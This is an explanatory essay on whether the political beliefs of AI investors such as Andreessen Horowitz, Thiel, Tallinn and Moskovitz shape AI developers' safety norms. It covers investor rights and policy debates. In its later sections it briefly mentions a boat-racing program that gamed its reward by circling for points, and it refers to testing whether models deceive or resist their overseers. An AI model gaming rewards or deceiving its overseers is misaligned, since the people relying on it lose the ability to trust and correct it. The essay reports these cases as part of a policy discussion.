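# Do the political commitments of AI investors shape the safety norms of the companies they fund?

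## AI investors, their legal rights and the ways they can affect safety practice

AI investors are the funds, companies, foundations and individuals that buy shares in AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that train and release AI models. By mid-2026 Anthropic had raised about $124 billion in venture funding and OpenAI about $182 billion, according to Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026), in *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor*. Some of the people making these investments hold strong public opinions about politics, technology and regulation. The companies they partly own decide how long to test a model, when to release it and who may use it for what. People disagree about whether investors' opinions influence those decisions, since profit, the founders' own convictions or the company's legal structure could explain the same choices. An investor's power to affect them depends on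 the rights attached to its shares, which vary greatly.

### Who funds AI developers

A venture capital firm buys stakes in young private companies with money raised mostly from others. Its general partners run the funds and choose the investments. Its limited partners, typically pension funds, endowments and wealthy families, supply the money but don't choose the investments. So when people speak of a venture firm's politics, they usually mean the politics of a handful of general partners. Stanford and colleagues put AI deals at $355.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or 86% of all US venture dollars. The share for the whole of 2025 was 65.4%, according to the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2026), the US industry's trade body.

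Much of what the industry counts as venture money comes from investors other than venture capital firms, especially technology companies. Deals that included corporate investors totaled $196.7 billion in 2025, according to GamesBeat's *U.S. Q4 VC investment results should renew optimism for 2026*, though the corporations supplied only part of that money. Corporate investors want more than a financial return. According to the law firm Robinson Bradshaw's *Strategic Venture Capital Handbook*, they usually pair the investment with a commercial agreement that gives them access to the young company's technology or products.

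A company that supplies an AI developer's computers and brings in its customers has influence over it beyond any votes it holds. Anthropic is an extreme case. When it listed on the stock exchange in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). But Anthropic had also committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $121 billion with Google over the following years, and it made about 44% of its revenue through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which sell competing AI.

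Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states, are another growing source of AI funding. Foreign funds often have reason to accept weak rights. The model Investors' Rights Agreement from NVCA (2025) warns that a foreign investor who sends even a non-voting observer to board meetings can bring the deal under review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens such deals for security risks. An optional clause in the agreement denies foreign investors non-public technical information.

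Philanthropic investors are much smaller. The Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation bought Anthropic shares that gave them no specific governance or voting rights. In ImpactAlpha's *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech*, Lyel Resner and Wilneida Negrón hoped that the foundations might still educate or inspire the company, but gave no example of this happening.

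After a company lists its shares, anyone can become an owner. Public shareholders usually get one vote per share, but they may still have little influence. At Anthropic, seven people hold 50.1% of the voting power (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). xAI reached the public market by merging with SpaceX, which then listed.

### What safety norms cover

A developer's safety norms are its written policies and its actual habits on testing, safeguards, release decisions, disclosure and permitted uses. The dangers behind them include harmful errors, criminals turning a model into a weapon, and theft of sensitive data, in the list that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives. Three invented examples show the range:

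- A pre-release test. Before any customer gets access, staff measure whether the new model can help a person without scientific training to make a dangerous pathogen.
- A threshold that triggers safeguards. If the model can break into a well-defended computer network unaided, the developer must block such requests and tighten its own security before release.
- A ban on a use. The terms of service forbid customers, governments included, to use the model for mass surveillance.

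Each of these would affect an investor differently. The test takes some weeks, the threshold can prevent a launch if the safeguards are not ready, and the ban loses the company customers.

Many developers now publish safety rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites frameworks from Amazon, Microsoft, the Korean company Naver and the Emirati company G42, among others, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a general move from statements of principle toward specific requirements for evaluation and deployment. Developers' safety habits are harder to observe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' documents on risk culture, among other things, and gave one company 10% on that item because its document showed only a plan to update its measures over time. The company's staff may be more or less careful than the document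 suggests. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls the practices of leading developers highly opaque, so anyone studying investors' influence on safety norms will mostly be examining the written rules.

### The rights an investment can carry

The largest developers negotiate their own terms, but the NVCA's template contracts are a fair guide to what American venture investors usually ask for. The basic template is the company's charter, the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*. Under it, investors receive preferred shares, which vote with the founders' common shares on most matters. Preferred holders elect one or more directors, common holders elect others, and the two groups together elect the rest. A director elected by investors still owes duties to the company and all its stockholders, and may not simply vote as the investors wish.

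Protective provisions also let investors veto listed company decisions. The list in the NVCA charter covers selling or winding up the company, changing the charter, issuing new shares that rank equal to or above the investors' own, paying dividends, borrowing beyond a set amount and changing the size of the board. It does not cover product releases or testing. The closest item is an optional veto over the company issuing cryptocurrency. Investors can evidently get a particular line of business added to the list when it worries them enough, so a veto over certain model releases would be unusual but would take a familiar form.

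AngelList's *Protective Provisions* explains that a veto is in some ways stronger than a board seat, because it can block a decision that the whole board supports. The notes to the NVCA charter also cite Delaware case law under which stockholders, unlike directors, may generally give or refuse consent in their own economic interest. Consent comes from a negotiated proportion of the preferred shares, so a single investor has a veto to itself only if it owns enough of them or bargains for a separate vote. Lists of vetoes tend to grow with each funding round, according to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*, and founders push back by, for example, removing the investors' vote on actions the board has approved.

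Investors' information rights mostly concern money. Under NVCA's model agreement, larger investors receive accounts, the annual budget and share counts, and may visit the company and question its officers, but the company can withhold trade secrets and confidential information. Results of safety tests might well fall under that exception. Some investors negotiate a non-voting observer at board meetings, but the company can exclude the observer from discussions of secrets. An investor with no director may instead have a right to consult with and advise management on significant business issues, as in NVCA's *Management Rights Letter* (2020). The closest provision to a safety norm in the NVCA agreement is an optional promise to assess cybersecurity risks and limit access to the company's secrets within 180 days. For an AI developer, those secrets would include the model itself. The information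 and observer rights end when the company lists its shares.

An investor can also decline to fund the next round. This needs no special clause, but the charter may penalise it. Under an optional "pay-to-play" term, investors who don't take part have some or all of their preferred shares converted into common shares, losing the privileges attached to them. Investors can also agree to provide money in instalments. NVCA (2025) added terms to its templates for releasing funds by date or milestone, and Stanford and colleagues found that many of the largest rounds come in instalments or include earlier promises. The investor has to pay once the company reaches the milestone, so its leverage comes mainly from setting the milestone. A milestone such as a product launch by June gives the company a reason to hurry, whatever anyone involved believes about safety.

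An investor's threat to withhold money is less effective when other investors are offering it. American investment terms remain relatively favorable to founders because investors compete hard for good technology companies, according to Singapore's venture capital association (SVCA, 2025).

### What a 5% investor can and cannot force

Suppose an investor puts $500 million into an AI developer valued at $10 billion after the deal, giving it a 5% stake. The investor also gets one of seven board seats and, by special agreement, its own veto over a sale of the company. The developer has a new model almost ready, but the safety team wants another month of tests, which the investor thinks would be a waste of time.

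The investor cannot order the release. Shareholders do not ordinarily vote on product launches, and a 5% stake would not carry such a vote anyway. The investor's director has one of seven board votes and needs three allies for a majority. The same limits apply if the investor is cautious and wants the model held back. The director can still read the board papers, ask to see the test results, put the release on the agenda and argue. This may influence an undecided board considerably, but it may have very little effect if the founders control the other six seats.

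At the start, the investor could have asked that no major release go ahead without its own director's approval. Under Delaware law, that requirement has to be in the charter and is invalid in a side agreement, according to a JD Supra summary of changes to the NVCA documents. In the example, nobody wrote such a requirement.

The veto over a sale gives the investor no leverage until someone wants to buy the company. It then gives strong leverage, because the investor can refuse consent until it gets something it wants, which might include a promise about future releases.

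Suppose that a year later the developer raises $2 billion at a valuation of $20 billion, so the new shares make up 10% of the company. If the investor doesn't take part, its stake falls from 5% to 4.5%. The standard right of first offer lets it stay at 5% by buying 5% of the new shares for $100 million. If it refuses, the developer has to find other buyers for a twentieth of the round, and probably can. But if the founders had been counting on this investor for $1 billion and had nobody else to ask, they would listen carefully to its views on testing, even though it still had only a 5% stake and one director. In this example, the investor's influence depends less on the size of its stake than on how badly the company needs its money.

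### Five routes from belief to norm

An investor's belief could come to match, or to shape, a developer's safety norms in at least five ways:

1. Selection. The investor funds companies whose norms it already likes, and nobody changes a policy.
2. Formal control. The investor uses votes, directors, vetoes or the next round to get a norm adopted, weakened or dropped.
3. Advice and shared culture. Investors recommend executives, introduce customers and talk to founders every week, and the founders come to see things their way. Resner and Negrón, writing in ImpactAlpha, think this works best early, because a company's culture hardens as it matures.
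4. Founders adjusting in order to be fundable. A founder who expects investors to dislike a strict release policy writes a looser one before the first meeting. No one has to ask.
5. Changes in the law. Investors pay for lobbying and election campaigns, and the resulting statutes alter what every developer must do. One such change is preemption, a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same subject.

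The main distinction is between selection, in which investors fund companies whose norms they already favor, and influence, in which a company changes its norms after the investment or to obtain it. Influence includes formal control, advice and founders' anticipation of what investors want. If there is only selection, a developer would have had the same norms with a different owner. Selection can still matter and do harm, because if every large fund preferred the same kind of founder, companies with other norms would stay small or close, and the industry's norms would shift without any company changing its own.

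Dates help to distinguish influence from selection, up to a point. If a company weakens its safety policy six months after a new director arrives, the change looks like influence, while a policy that was already weak looks like selection. This test fails when a founder loosens the policy in advance to attract investment, because the change comes before the investment that prompted it. Comparing companies that investors have and haven't invested in also fails if those investors get a rule repealed, because the rule disappears for both groups and the comparison will find no difference.

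Direct evidence is thin. Adekoya (2025), a literature review of four American venture firms, concluded that the firms shape safety through deals and board seats, but acknowledged that its argument that profit outweighs voluntary safety measures rested on public statements and lobbying rather than internal data. Public statements are good evidence of what an investor thinks but reveal little about what happened in a boardroom.

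### Telling belief from financial interest

An ideological commitment is a belief about politics, culture or technology that an investor would act on even if it reduced their returns. A financial interest is the prospect of those returns. The investor in the earlier example who wants to skip the month of tests could be convinced that technology must never slow down, or could have no such convictions and want the revenue a month sooner. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that competition alone gives developers across the industry an incentive to put speed ahead of thorough safety work. When both explanations predict the same conduct equally well, observing it gives no reason to prefer either.

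Caution is just as ambiguous. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance, audits, customers' purchasing standards and investors' own checks can make safety pay. They value an AI investment with a simple formula:

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

Risk-adjusted value is RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the average expected return, σ(X) is the spread of possible outcomes and λ is the investor's dislike of risk. In an invented example, releasing a model now has an expected return of $3 billion with a spread of $4 billion, while releasing it after more tests has an expected return of $2.5 billion with a spread of $2 billion. An investor with λ = 0.1 values releasing now at $2.6 billion and waiting at $2.3 billion, so they prefer to release now. An investor with λ = 0.5 values the same options at $1 billion and $1.5 billion, so they prefer to wait. The two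 investors disagree about a safety norm even though neither holds a political view. The formula also leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone adds it to the expected return, so financial caution covers only the accidents that the investor would pay for.

Better evidence comes from cases where an investor's beliefs conflict with its financial interests, such as when it turns down a deal it expects to be profitable or supports a company that gives up a large contract over a banned use. But an apparent sacrifice can be an investment in reputation, and a general partner who puts a belief ahead of returns passes most of the cost to the limited partners. Investments that seem to contradict an investor's beliefs are also hard to interpret. Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen is a critic of AI safety regulation, backed Safe Superintelligence, a developer founded on a promise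 of safety, as Adekoya records. The expected return may have outweighed the belief, or the belief may have been only about regulation and not about safety work that a private company chooses to do.

An investor's beliefs can also affect its estimates. An enthusiast for fast technological progress may sincerely expect higher returns and fewer accidents from an early release than a pessimist does, even if both calculate expected profit in the same way. Such an investor is pursuing profit and acting on a worldview at once. To show an ideological commitment in the strict sense, one would have to find the investor accepting a loss by its own estimates.

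## What leading AI investors believe about technology, politics and regulation

The fullest statements of belief by any AI investor come from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture firm whose founders and staff have published essays on AI policy since 2023. The firm's posts carry a legal notice that the views are those of the people quoted, not the firm, but several of the writers also explain what the firm advocates.

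### Andreessen's case for building AI quickly

Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, set out his reasons in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which a16z published in June 2023. Smarter people do better at almost everything, he argues, and humans have used their intelligence to raise living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. AI adds to that intelligence, so he considers developing and spreading it a moral obligation. He then takes up five dangers that people attribute to AI, and accepts only the last:

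- AI will kill everyone. Andreessen calls this a category error. AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. It isn't alive, so in his view it has no goals and cannot want to hurt anyone. He adds that believers in this danger offer no hypothesis that anyone could test.
- AI will ruin society with hateful or false output. He grants that every service has to ban some content, such as child pornography. But he expects any system of restrictions to keep growing, as he says it did on social media, and he sees "AI alignment" as a small group's attempt to impose its morality on everyone else.
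- AI will take all the jobs. He replies that new technology lowers prices, people spend what they save on other things, and that spending creates work.
- AI will make inequality much worse. He thinks the owners of a technology get richest by selling it to everybody, so it spreads.
- AI will help bad people do bad things. He agrees. His remedy is to enforce the criminal law and to use AI for defense against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

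He says the greatest danger is a sixth one, that China will come to dominate AI. This gives him a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on the other five.

The argument about goals is the weakest of these. A chess program isn't alive either, but it still picks moves that lead to a win. People who worry about AI's goals mean this kind of behavior, directed at an outcome the system's makers did not intend. Andreessen's complaint about testing is stronger. Developers have since partly answered it with thresholds specific enough to measure, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network. However, these thresholds cover what a model can do and reveal little about what it would try to do.

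Andreessen also distrusts campaigns for regulation. He uses a distinction economists draw from Prohibition between Baptists, who sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and bootleggers, who made money from the ban. In AI, he says, the bootleggers include people whose salaries or grants depend on alarm about the technology, and companies that want rules to shield them from competition. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to restrain the big banks, but he says they grew much larger afterward. The same suspicion applies to a16z, which profits when the startups it invests in face fewer rules. Andreessen concedes that exposing motives is not enough and that one has to judge the arguments on their merits.

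In October 2023 Andreessen published a second, angrier essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He uses "techno-optimism" to mean the view that faster technological growth is the main source of human welfare and that nobody should slow it. Fortune (2023) reported that the manifesto runs to 5,200 words and repeats "We believe" 113 times. 404 Media quoted its list of enemies, which are ideas rather than people and include "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Andreessen also calls impeding AI a form of murder, arguing that AI could save people who will die if it is delayed.

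Several items on that list are names of departments inside technology companies, so the manifesto is about more than government. Andreessen's own conduct was milder, and he evidently accepted such departments at a company he helped oversee. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) pointed out that his firm had a written code of ethics and that he sat on the board of Meta, which employed a large trust and safety staff.

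### Little Tech, Trump and the rules a16z would accept

The firm turned this outlook into a political program in July 2024. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) described bad government policy as the greatest threat to startups, which they call "Little Tech". They argue that large companies persuade governments to write rules that startups cannot afford to follow, and that the resulting monopolies lead to stagnation. As evidence of stagnation, they cite US productivity growth, which is lower than before the 1970s despite the spread of computers. They promised to back politicians who support startups and oppose those who don't, whatever their party or position on other issues.

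Later that month both founders endorsed Donald Trump for president. On their podcast they criticized the Biden administration's approach to cryptocurrency and AI and its plan to tax unrealized gains, the rise in value of shares the owner hasn't sold. Kris Yotam's wiki entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, citing a New York Times report, attributes Andreessen's move to Trump to Biden's proposed minimum income tax on billionaires. Self-interest could explain a billionaire's opposition to that tax, but so could concern for startups, because founders hold most of their wealth in unsold shares. In October 2024 Horowitz told staff that he would donate to support Kamala Harris, a friend of his, though he and Andreessen still shared a position on technology.

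Since 2025, a16z's policy staff have based their arguments about regulation on the distinction between developing AI and using it. Governments punish people who commit crimes with computers but have no general law on how to build a computer, and *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) argues that they should treat AI the same way. Fraud is the standard example. In a guide to liability law, the firm asks whether a government would prevent more fraud by prosecuting fraudsters or by making every developer assess how someone might misuse its product.

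Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), told Marketplace (2025) that regulating development would slow American companies just as a competitive Chinese model had appeared. He denied that the firm wanted no action at all. In a16z's podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, he and two colleagues argued that regulation should focus on harmful uses until people better understand AI's marginal risks. A marginal risk is the danger AI adds to what people could already do without it, for example with a search engine.

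In *The Precautionary Empire* (2025), Collin McCune, who runs the firm's government affairs, named three bills it opposes. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. California's AB 1018 concerns automated decisions about people, and New York's RAISE Act concerns safety plans at large developers. McCune says SB 1047 would have banned open source, the practice of publishing a model for anyone to download and alter. The final bill contained no such ban, though its critics reasonably feared that developers would stop publishing models if they could be liable for what strangers did with them.

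Taken together, the firm's policy texts give a fairly exact list of what it would and wouldn't accept:

| Question | Rules a16z opposes | Rules a16z accepts |
|---|---|---|
| What should the law target? | How developers build and train models | Harmful uses, such as fraud, under existing law and new laws that close real gaps |
| Which government should act? | States, when they regulate how models are built | States, when they police harmful uses; Congress, on model design and performance |
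| Which companies should a threshold catch? | Those above a set training cost or amount of computing power | Those with a large presence in the market |
| What must a company do in advance? | Pay for audits, impact assessments and extensive disclosures | Meet a national transparency standard |
| How should regulators enforce? | By suing companies before explaining the rules | By giving guidance first and letting startups experiment under supervision |

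Two of the entries on the right seem inconsistent with the rest. Although a16z argued against regulating development, it also asks the federal government to take over laws on the "design, construction, and performance" of models. That request is meant to stop fifty states from making such laws, and it doesn't commit the firm to supporting any particular federal one. The other entry, the transparency standard, looks like a real concession. It appears in a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, from late 2025, which also has a part on catastrophic risks and presents innovation and safety as compatible. Timing may have helped, since a firm that wanted Congress to displace state rules had to offer a replacement. According to The Daily Upside, nearly 300 state lawmakers had signed a letter against curbing state AI laws, and California had just required developers of advanced models to publish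 safety reports.

The main objection to regulating only the use of AI is that punishment may not prevent the worst harms. Prosecution deters fraudsters, and courts can order repayment. But prosecution does much less to deter someone who releases a pathogen and expects to die, and no court can undo the release. The developer may be the last party able to prevent such harms, which is the reason for testing models before release. a16z answers that rules on development are hard to define and quickly go out of date. Its partner Guido Appenzeller, in a conversation about thresholds that the firm published, compared passing such a law today to setting a time bomb. As computing gets cheaper, a cost or computing threshold that covers only the largest companies now could cover startups in a few years. That is a good argument for updating thresholds, but it doesn't show how punishment after the fact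 would prevent a mass killing.

The firm was still optimistic in 2026. In May, general partner David George called the idea of an AI "job apocalypse" a complete fantasy, as Fortune (2026) reported. Andreessen had made the same argument in 2023, when the models were far weaker.

### Thiel on safety and the stagnant world state

Peter Thiel, who co-founded the venture firm Founders Fund and the data-analysis company Palantir, has long held that progress outside computing slowed sharply around the 1970s, and he regards continued stagnation as a danger in itself. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, he argued that people frightened of nuclear war, climate change or AI will look for a government strong enough to protect them. In his view, only a world government could do so everywhere, and it would have to hold back science to keep its promise. Thiel identifies such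 a government with the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules before the end of the world.

Thiel developed his idea of the Antichrist in private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, a first essay for the religious magazine *First Things*, more lectures in Rome in March 2026, and a second *First Things* essay, written with Sam Wolfe, in July 2026. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes the July essay. Thiel and Wolfe think the Antichrist today would be a kindly administrator who talks about ethics, safety and global coordination, and who cites existential risks to justify sweeping powers, rather than the mad scientist people might have imagined in earlier centuries. They take this portrait from a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist wins the world over by offering peace and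 then rules it. They compare this to the theologian Hans Küng's project for an ethic that all religions could share, because they suspect that any single moral consensus makes the same promise.

In the theory, the people Thiel calls legionnaires are climate activists such as Greta Thunberg and AI safety researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. He thinks that, out of naivety rather than evil intent, they are helping to create treaties, uniform regulations and coordinated AI moratoriums that a future tyrant could take over. In 2026 he reportedly made the same charge against Pope Leo XIV, who is open to regulating AI.

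Without the theology, the argument is that a ban on dangerous AI works only if it holds everywhere, that enforcing it everywhere takes a power nobody can escape, and that such a power is worse than the risk it was meant to prevent. Andreessen reasons similarly in the 2023 essay, where he asks whether a world government would have to monitor every computer. The second claim is the weak one, because countries have limited nuclear weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals by treaty without creating a world state, although inspectors can find a uranium plant more easily than they can find software. How much power an AI agreement would need depends on whether advanced AI continues to require enormous data centers, which are hard to hide.

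Lichtenberg makes a different objection, that the theory suits Thiel too well. Palantir depends on light oversight of surveillance, and Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who would like to regulate his companies. Lichtenberg notes that Thiel has studied these questions for a long time under the influence of the philosopher René Girard, and doesn't conclude that he is insincere. But Lichtenberg thinks the theory closes off debate, because people can't bargain in good faith over the details of a rule if one side believes the other is serving the Antichrist. Thiel attacked regulation on economic grounds for decades before the lectures, so his opposition can't have begun with the theology.

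### Investing by conservative values

Omeed Malik and Christopher Buskirk founded 1789 Capital, and Donald Trump Jr. became a partner after the 2024 election. The firm defines itself against ESG investing, which judges companies on environmental, social and governance standards as well as profit. Malik proposes entrepreneurship, innovation and growth instead. In practice, the firm looks for companies that serve conservative customers, that bring manufacturing back to the United States, or that other investors avoid for political reasons.

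The last group shows how investors' values and financial interests can favor the same investment. In a hypothetical example, a weapons startup is worth $100 million based on its business prospects, but so many funds refuse to consider it that it has to sell shares at a valuation of $80 million. A fund willing to invest in weapons buys at that price and gains 25% once the others change their minds. Its partners may have invested because they believe in national defense or because the shares were underpriced.

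This approach doesn't cover how long a developer should test a model. Its most relevant part for safety norms is the opposition to companies pursuing social goals. An investor who shares that view might object to a developer training its models to avoid political or racial bias, but could still want strict safeguards against cyberattacks.

### Investors who fear AI

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, began worrying about AI long before it became a good investment. He helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. He is concerned that machines more capable than people could pursue goals that people can no longer correct, a possibility that Andreessen rules out. In March 2023 he signed the institute's open letter asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months.

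Tallinn favors much stronger rules than any that a16z accepts. His published priorities as a donor include certification of large data centers, speed limits on AI development, liability laws and a way to switch AI off worldwide. He has also invested in AI developers, including Anthropic. Yet after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days, Tallinn told the news site Semafor that the world should not rely on voluntary governance schemes.

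Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and another early Anthropic investor, came to AI through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mainly through Good Ventures and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and has been one of the largest funders of AI safety research. In May 2023, Moskovitz and Tallinn signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

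Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker also runs a program to speed up scientific progress and remove obstacles to building homes and infrastructure, and Andreessen could endorse much of it. Moskovitz and Tuna are not against technology in general, but they disagree with Andreessen about whether AI is an exception. If a mistake with AI could be permanent, the usual method of building something, seeing what breaks and fixing it stops working, because there may be nobody left who can fix it. Andreessen denies that AI could cause a disaster of that kind, so he sees no need to treat it as an exception.

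### Khosla, Hoffman and the limits of party

Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures and an early investor in OpenAI, supports Democrats and has campaigned against Trump. But he opposed SB 1047, as a16z did, and he too considers China a far greater danger than an AI that turns against its makers. In 2024 he argued publicly with Andreessen about open source, comparing publishing the most advanced models to publishing the work of the Manhattan Project. Also unlike Andreessen, he expects AI to become able to do most of the work in most jobs, and thinks governments may have to pay people a basic income. His firm is politically mixed, since his partner Keith Rabois has supported Trump.

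Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture firm Greylock, is another prominent Democratic donor and is optimistic about AI. *Superagency* (2025), which he wrote with Greg Beato, defends iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a model early to many people, watches what goes wrong and corrects it in the next version. Hoffman considers this a way to make AI safe, since no laboratory can foresee everything that millions of users will try. The approach works well for small, visible errors but badly for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because the first failure might be a disaster.

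Elon Musk, who controls xAI, spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024, a year after signing the pause letter that Tallinn also signed. An investor's party is therefore a poor guide to their opinion of AI's dangers. Two opponents of the same bill can also disagree about whether a developer should publish its models.

### The autumn 2026 calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Musk was returning to a position he had signed on to in 2023, after spending much of the time since then building one of the largest AI developers.

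Amodei followed in November with principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access similar to employees', a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and broader pacing of frontier AI. Nearly all of these would regulate development. Staff at a16z had already rejected audits and mandatory assessments in earlier writing, while Tallinn had wanted speed limits for years.

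David Sacks, a co-founder of the venture firm Craft Ventures and an adviser to Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). This is Andreessen's argument about bootleggers, and it fits the chief executives of the largest developers, who could afford auditors that a startup couldn't. The charge is weaker against rules that apply only to the most advanced models, because those rules would mostly bind the companies asking for them. But it becomes stronger if the threshold stays fixed while ordinary startups grow past it, as Appenzeller fears.

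Thiel and Wolfe's essay, published two months before Amodei's first call, already contains an objection to any slowdown that depends on an international agreement. The essay gives less reason to oppose a purely American law, and less still to oppose a company slowing down voluntarily.

### Which beliefs reach inside a company

A founder might spend three months checking a model for dangerous abilities and still oppose a law requiring such checks, because they think a legislature would write it clumsily. One way to tell whether an investor's belief bears on safety norms is to ask whether each of their reasons against a rule would also apply to a company that voluntarily did what the rule would require.

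Many of the investors' reasons for opposing regulation would not apply to safety measures that a company adopts voluntarily. The objection to fifty different state laws and the fear that big companies will capture a regulator apply only to government rules. Thiel's worry about a world state doesn't apply either, since a developer that runs its own tests creates no global authority. His contempt for safety researchers is harder to keep out of company decisions, because a developer has to decide whether to hire them and listen to them. Tallinn, on the other side of the debate, supports certifying data centers. That is a belief about government, but it rests on a fear that would also make him want caution from any company he owned.

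Other reasons apply to voluntary measures just as they do to legal ones:

- If AI cannot have goals, a developer wastes money by testing whether its model would deceive or resist the people in charge of it.
- If restrictions on output are censorship, a developer should loosen its usage policies and train its models to refuse less. Andreessen's exceptions for the worst content would remain.
- If every month of delay costs lives, a month of extra testing has to prevent at least as much harm as it causes.
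- If release is the best way to find faults, as Hoffman thinks, a developer should release early and put more of its effort into monitoring.
- If publishing a powerful model resembles publishing a bomb design, as Khosla thinks, a developer should keep the model to itself and guard it against theft.
- If a mistake could be permanent, as Tallinn and Moskovitz fear, a developer should be ready to hold a finished model back, even at a loss.

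The a16z liability guide objects that audits and assessments use up money and staff that startups lack. A voluntary audit uses the same resources, so an investor who opposes mandatory audits on these grounds has some reason to discourage voluntary ones at the companies it funds. But a company acting voluntarily can choose a cheaper test or skip one that is irrelevant to its product, which a statute may not allow. Andreessen's support for AI defenses against cyberattacks and biological weapons also leaves room for safety work, provided that it targets human criminals and not the model's own intentions.

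## Four views of whether investors' beliefs matter

An investor can hold beliefs directly relevant to how AI is tested and released without affecting the companies it funds. Some critics think investors hostile to regulation have made AI companies careless. Others think wealthy people who are frightened of AI have imposed their fears on companies and legislatures. A third group thinks investors seek profit whatever their politics, and a fourth thinks founders and company charters determine safety norms before investors have much influence.

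### Investors hostile to regulation weaken safety norms

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies, makes this case against a16z. The argument of Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, extended to AI developers, runs roughly like this:

1. Some powerful investors believe that slowing AI does harm, and they count much safety work as slowing it.
2. They fund founders who knowingly break rules or design products around gaps in consumer protection.
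3. They spend heavily to stop governments from closing those gaps.
4. Companies that skip precautions then grow faster than careful ones, and the careful ones relax to keep up.
5. So investors hostile to regulation leave the whole industry with weaker safety norms.

Johnston bases the second premise on a survey of 18 of the firm's "most notorious" investments, which he says isn't comprehensive. For the third, he points to a $100 million super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), former a16z partners in key government jobs, and an executive order against state AI laws that the firm had pushed for. The fourth premise matters most for AI developers, because the companies he describes mostly sell products such as companion apps, gambling and financial services. A carelessly made companion app can badly hurt its users without affecting how long OpenAI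 tests a model.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) give the argument some academic support. They studied regulatory capture in AI, in which companies shape how rules are made or enforced to benefit themselves. The most common justifications they found were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint. Andreessen uses all three. But people can repeat a convenient argument because they believe it, so its popularity is weak evidence of whether they are motivated by belief or money.

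Johnston's own case has the same difficulty. He argues that the lax rules a16z favors would increase its profits. If so, a firm with no convictions would lobby for them too. To show that beliefs matter, proponents of this view need examples where hostility to regulation led an investor to discourage a precaution that was cheap or even profitable.

The view predicts that developers with anti-regulation investors will have weaker safety policies than similar developers without them, and that policies will loosen after such investors arrive. It would count against the view if the difference disappeared among companies of the same size selling the same kind of product, or if these investors fought laws but left voluntary safety work alone. Sacks provides one example of the latter. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026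 he told the two developers they were free to slow down on their own, and said that product liability should discipline AI instead of a system of government approvals. This is weak evidence because he was criticizing both developers. The same statement from an investor about a company in its own portfolio that was about to launch a product would be stronger evidence.

### Safety-minded funders impose their own ideology

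Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the opposite accusation in October 2025, just after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a speech. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. With AI, Clark said, the light shows real creatures, which their makers grow without fully understanding them. He recalled a program that he and Dario Amodei had written about at OpenAI in 2016. It was meant to win a boat race but never finished, because it earned more points by circling through the same barrel, even as it crashed into walls and caught fire. Clark wanted the public to force AI companies to publish what they know about jobs, mental health and systems that pursue the wrong goals. He also complained that some people were spending huge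 sums to persuade everyone that AI is just a tool.

Sacks replied on X the next day, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and calling it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The two sides were already at odds. Anthropic had opposed a ban on state AI laws and had reportedly refused to let federal law enforcement use its models for domestic surveillance, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*.

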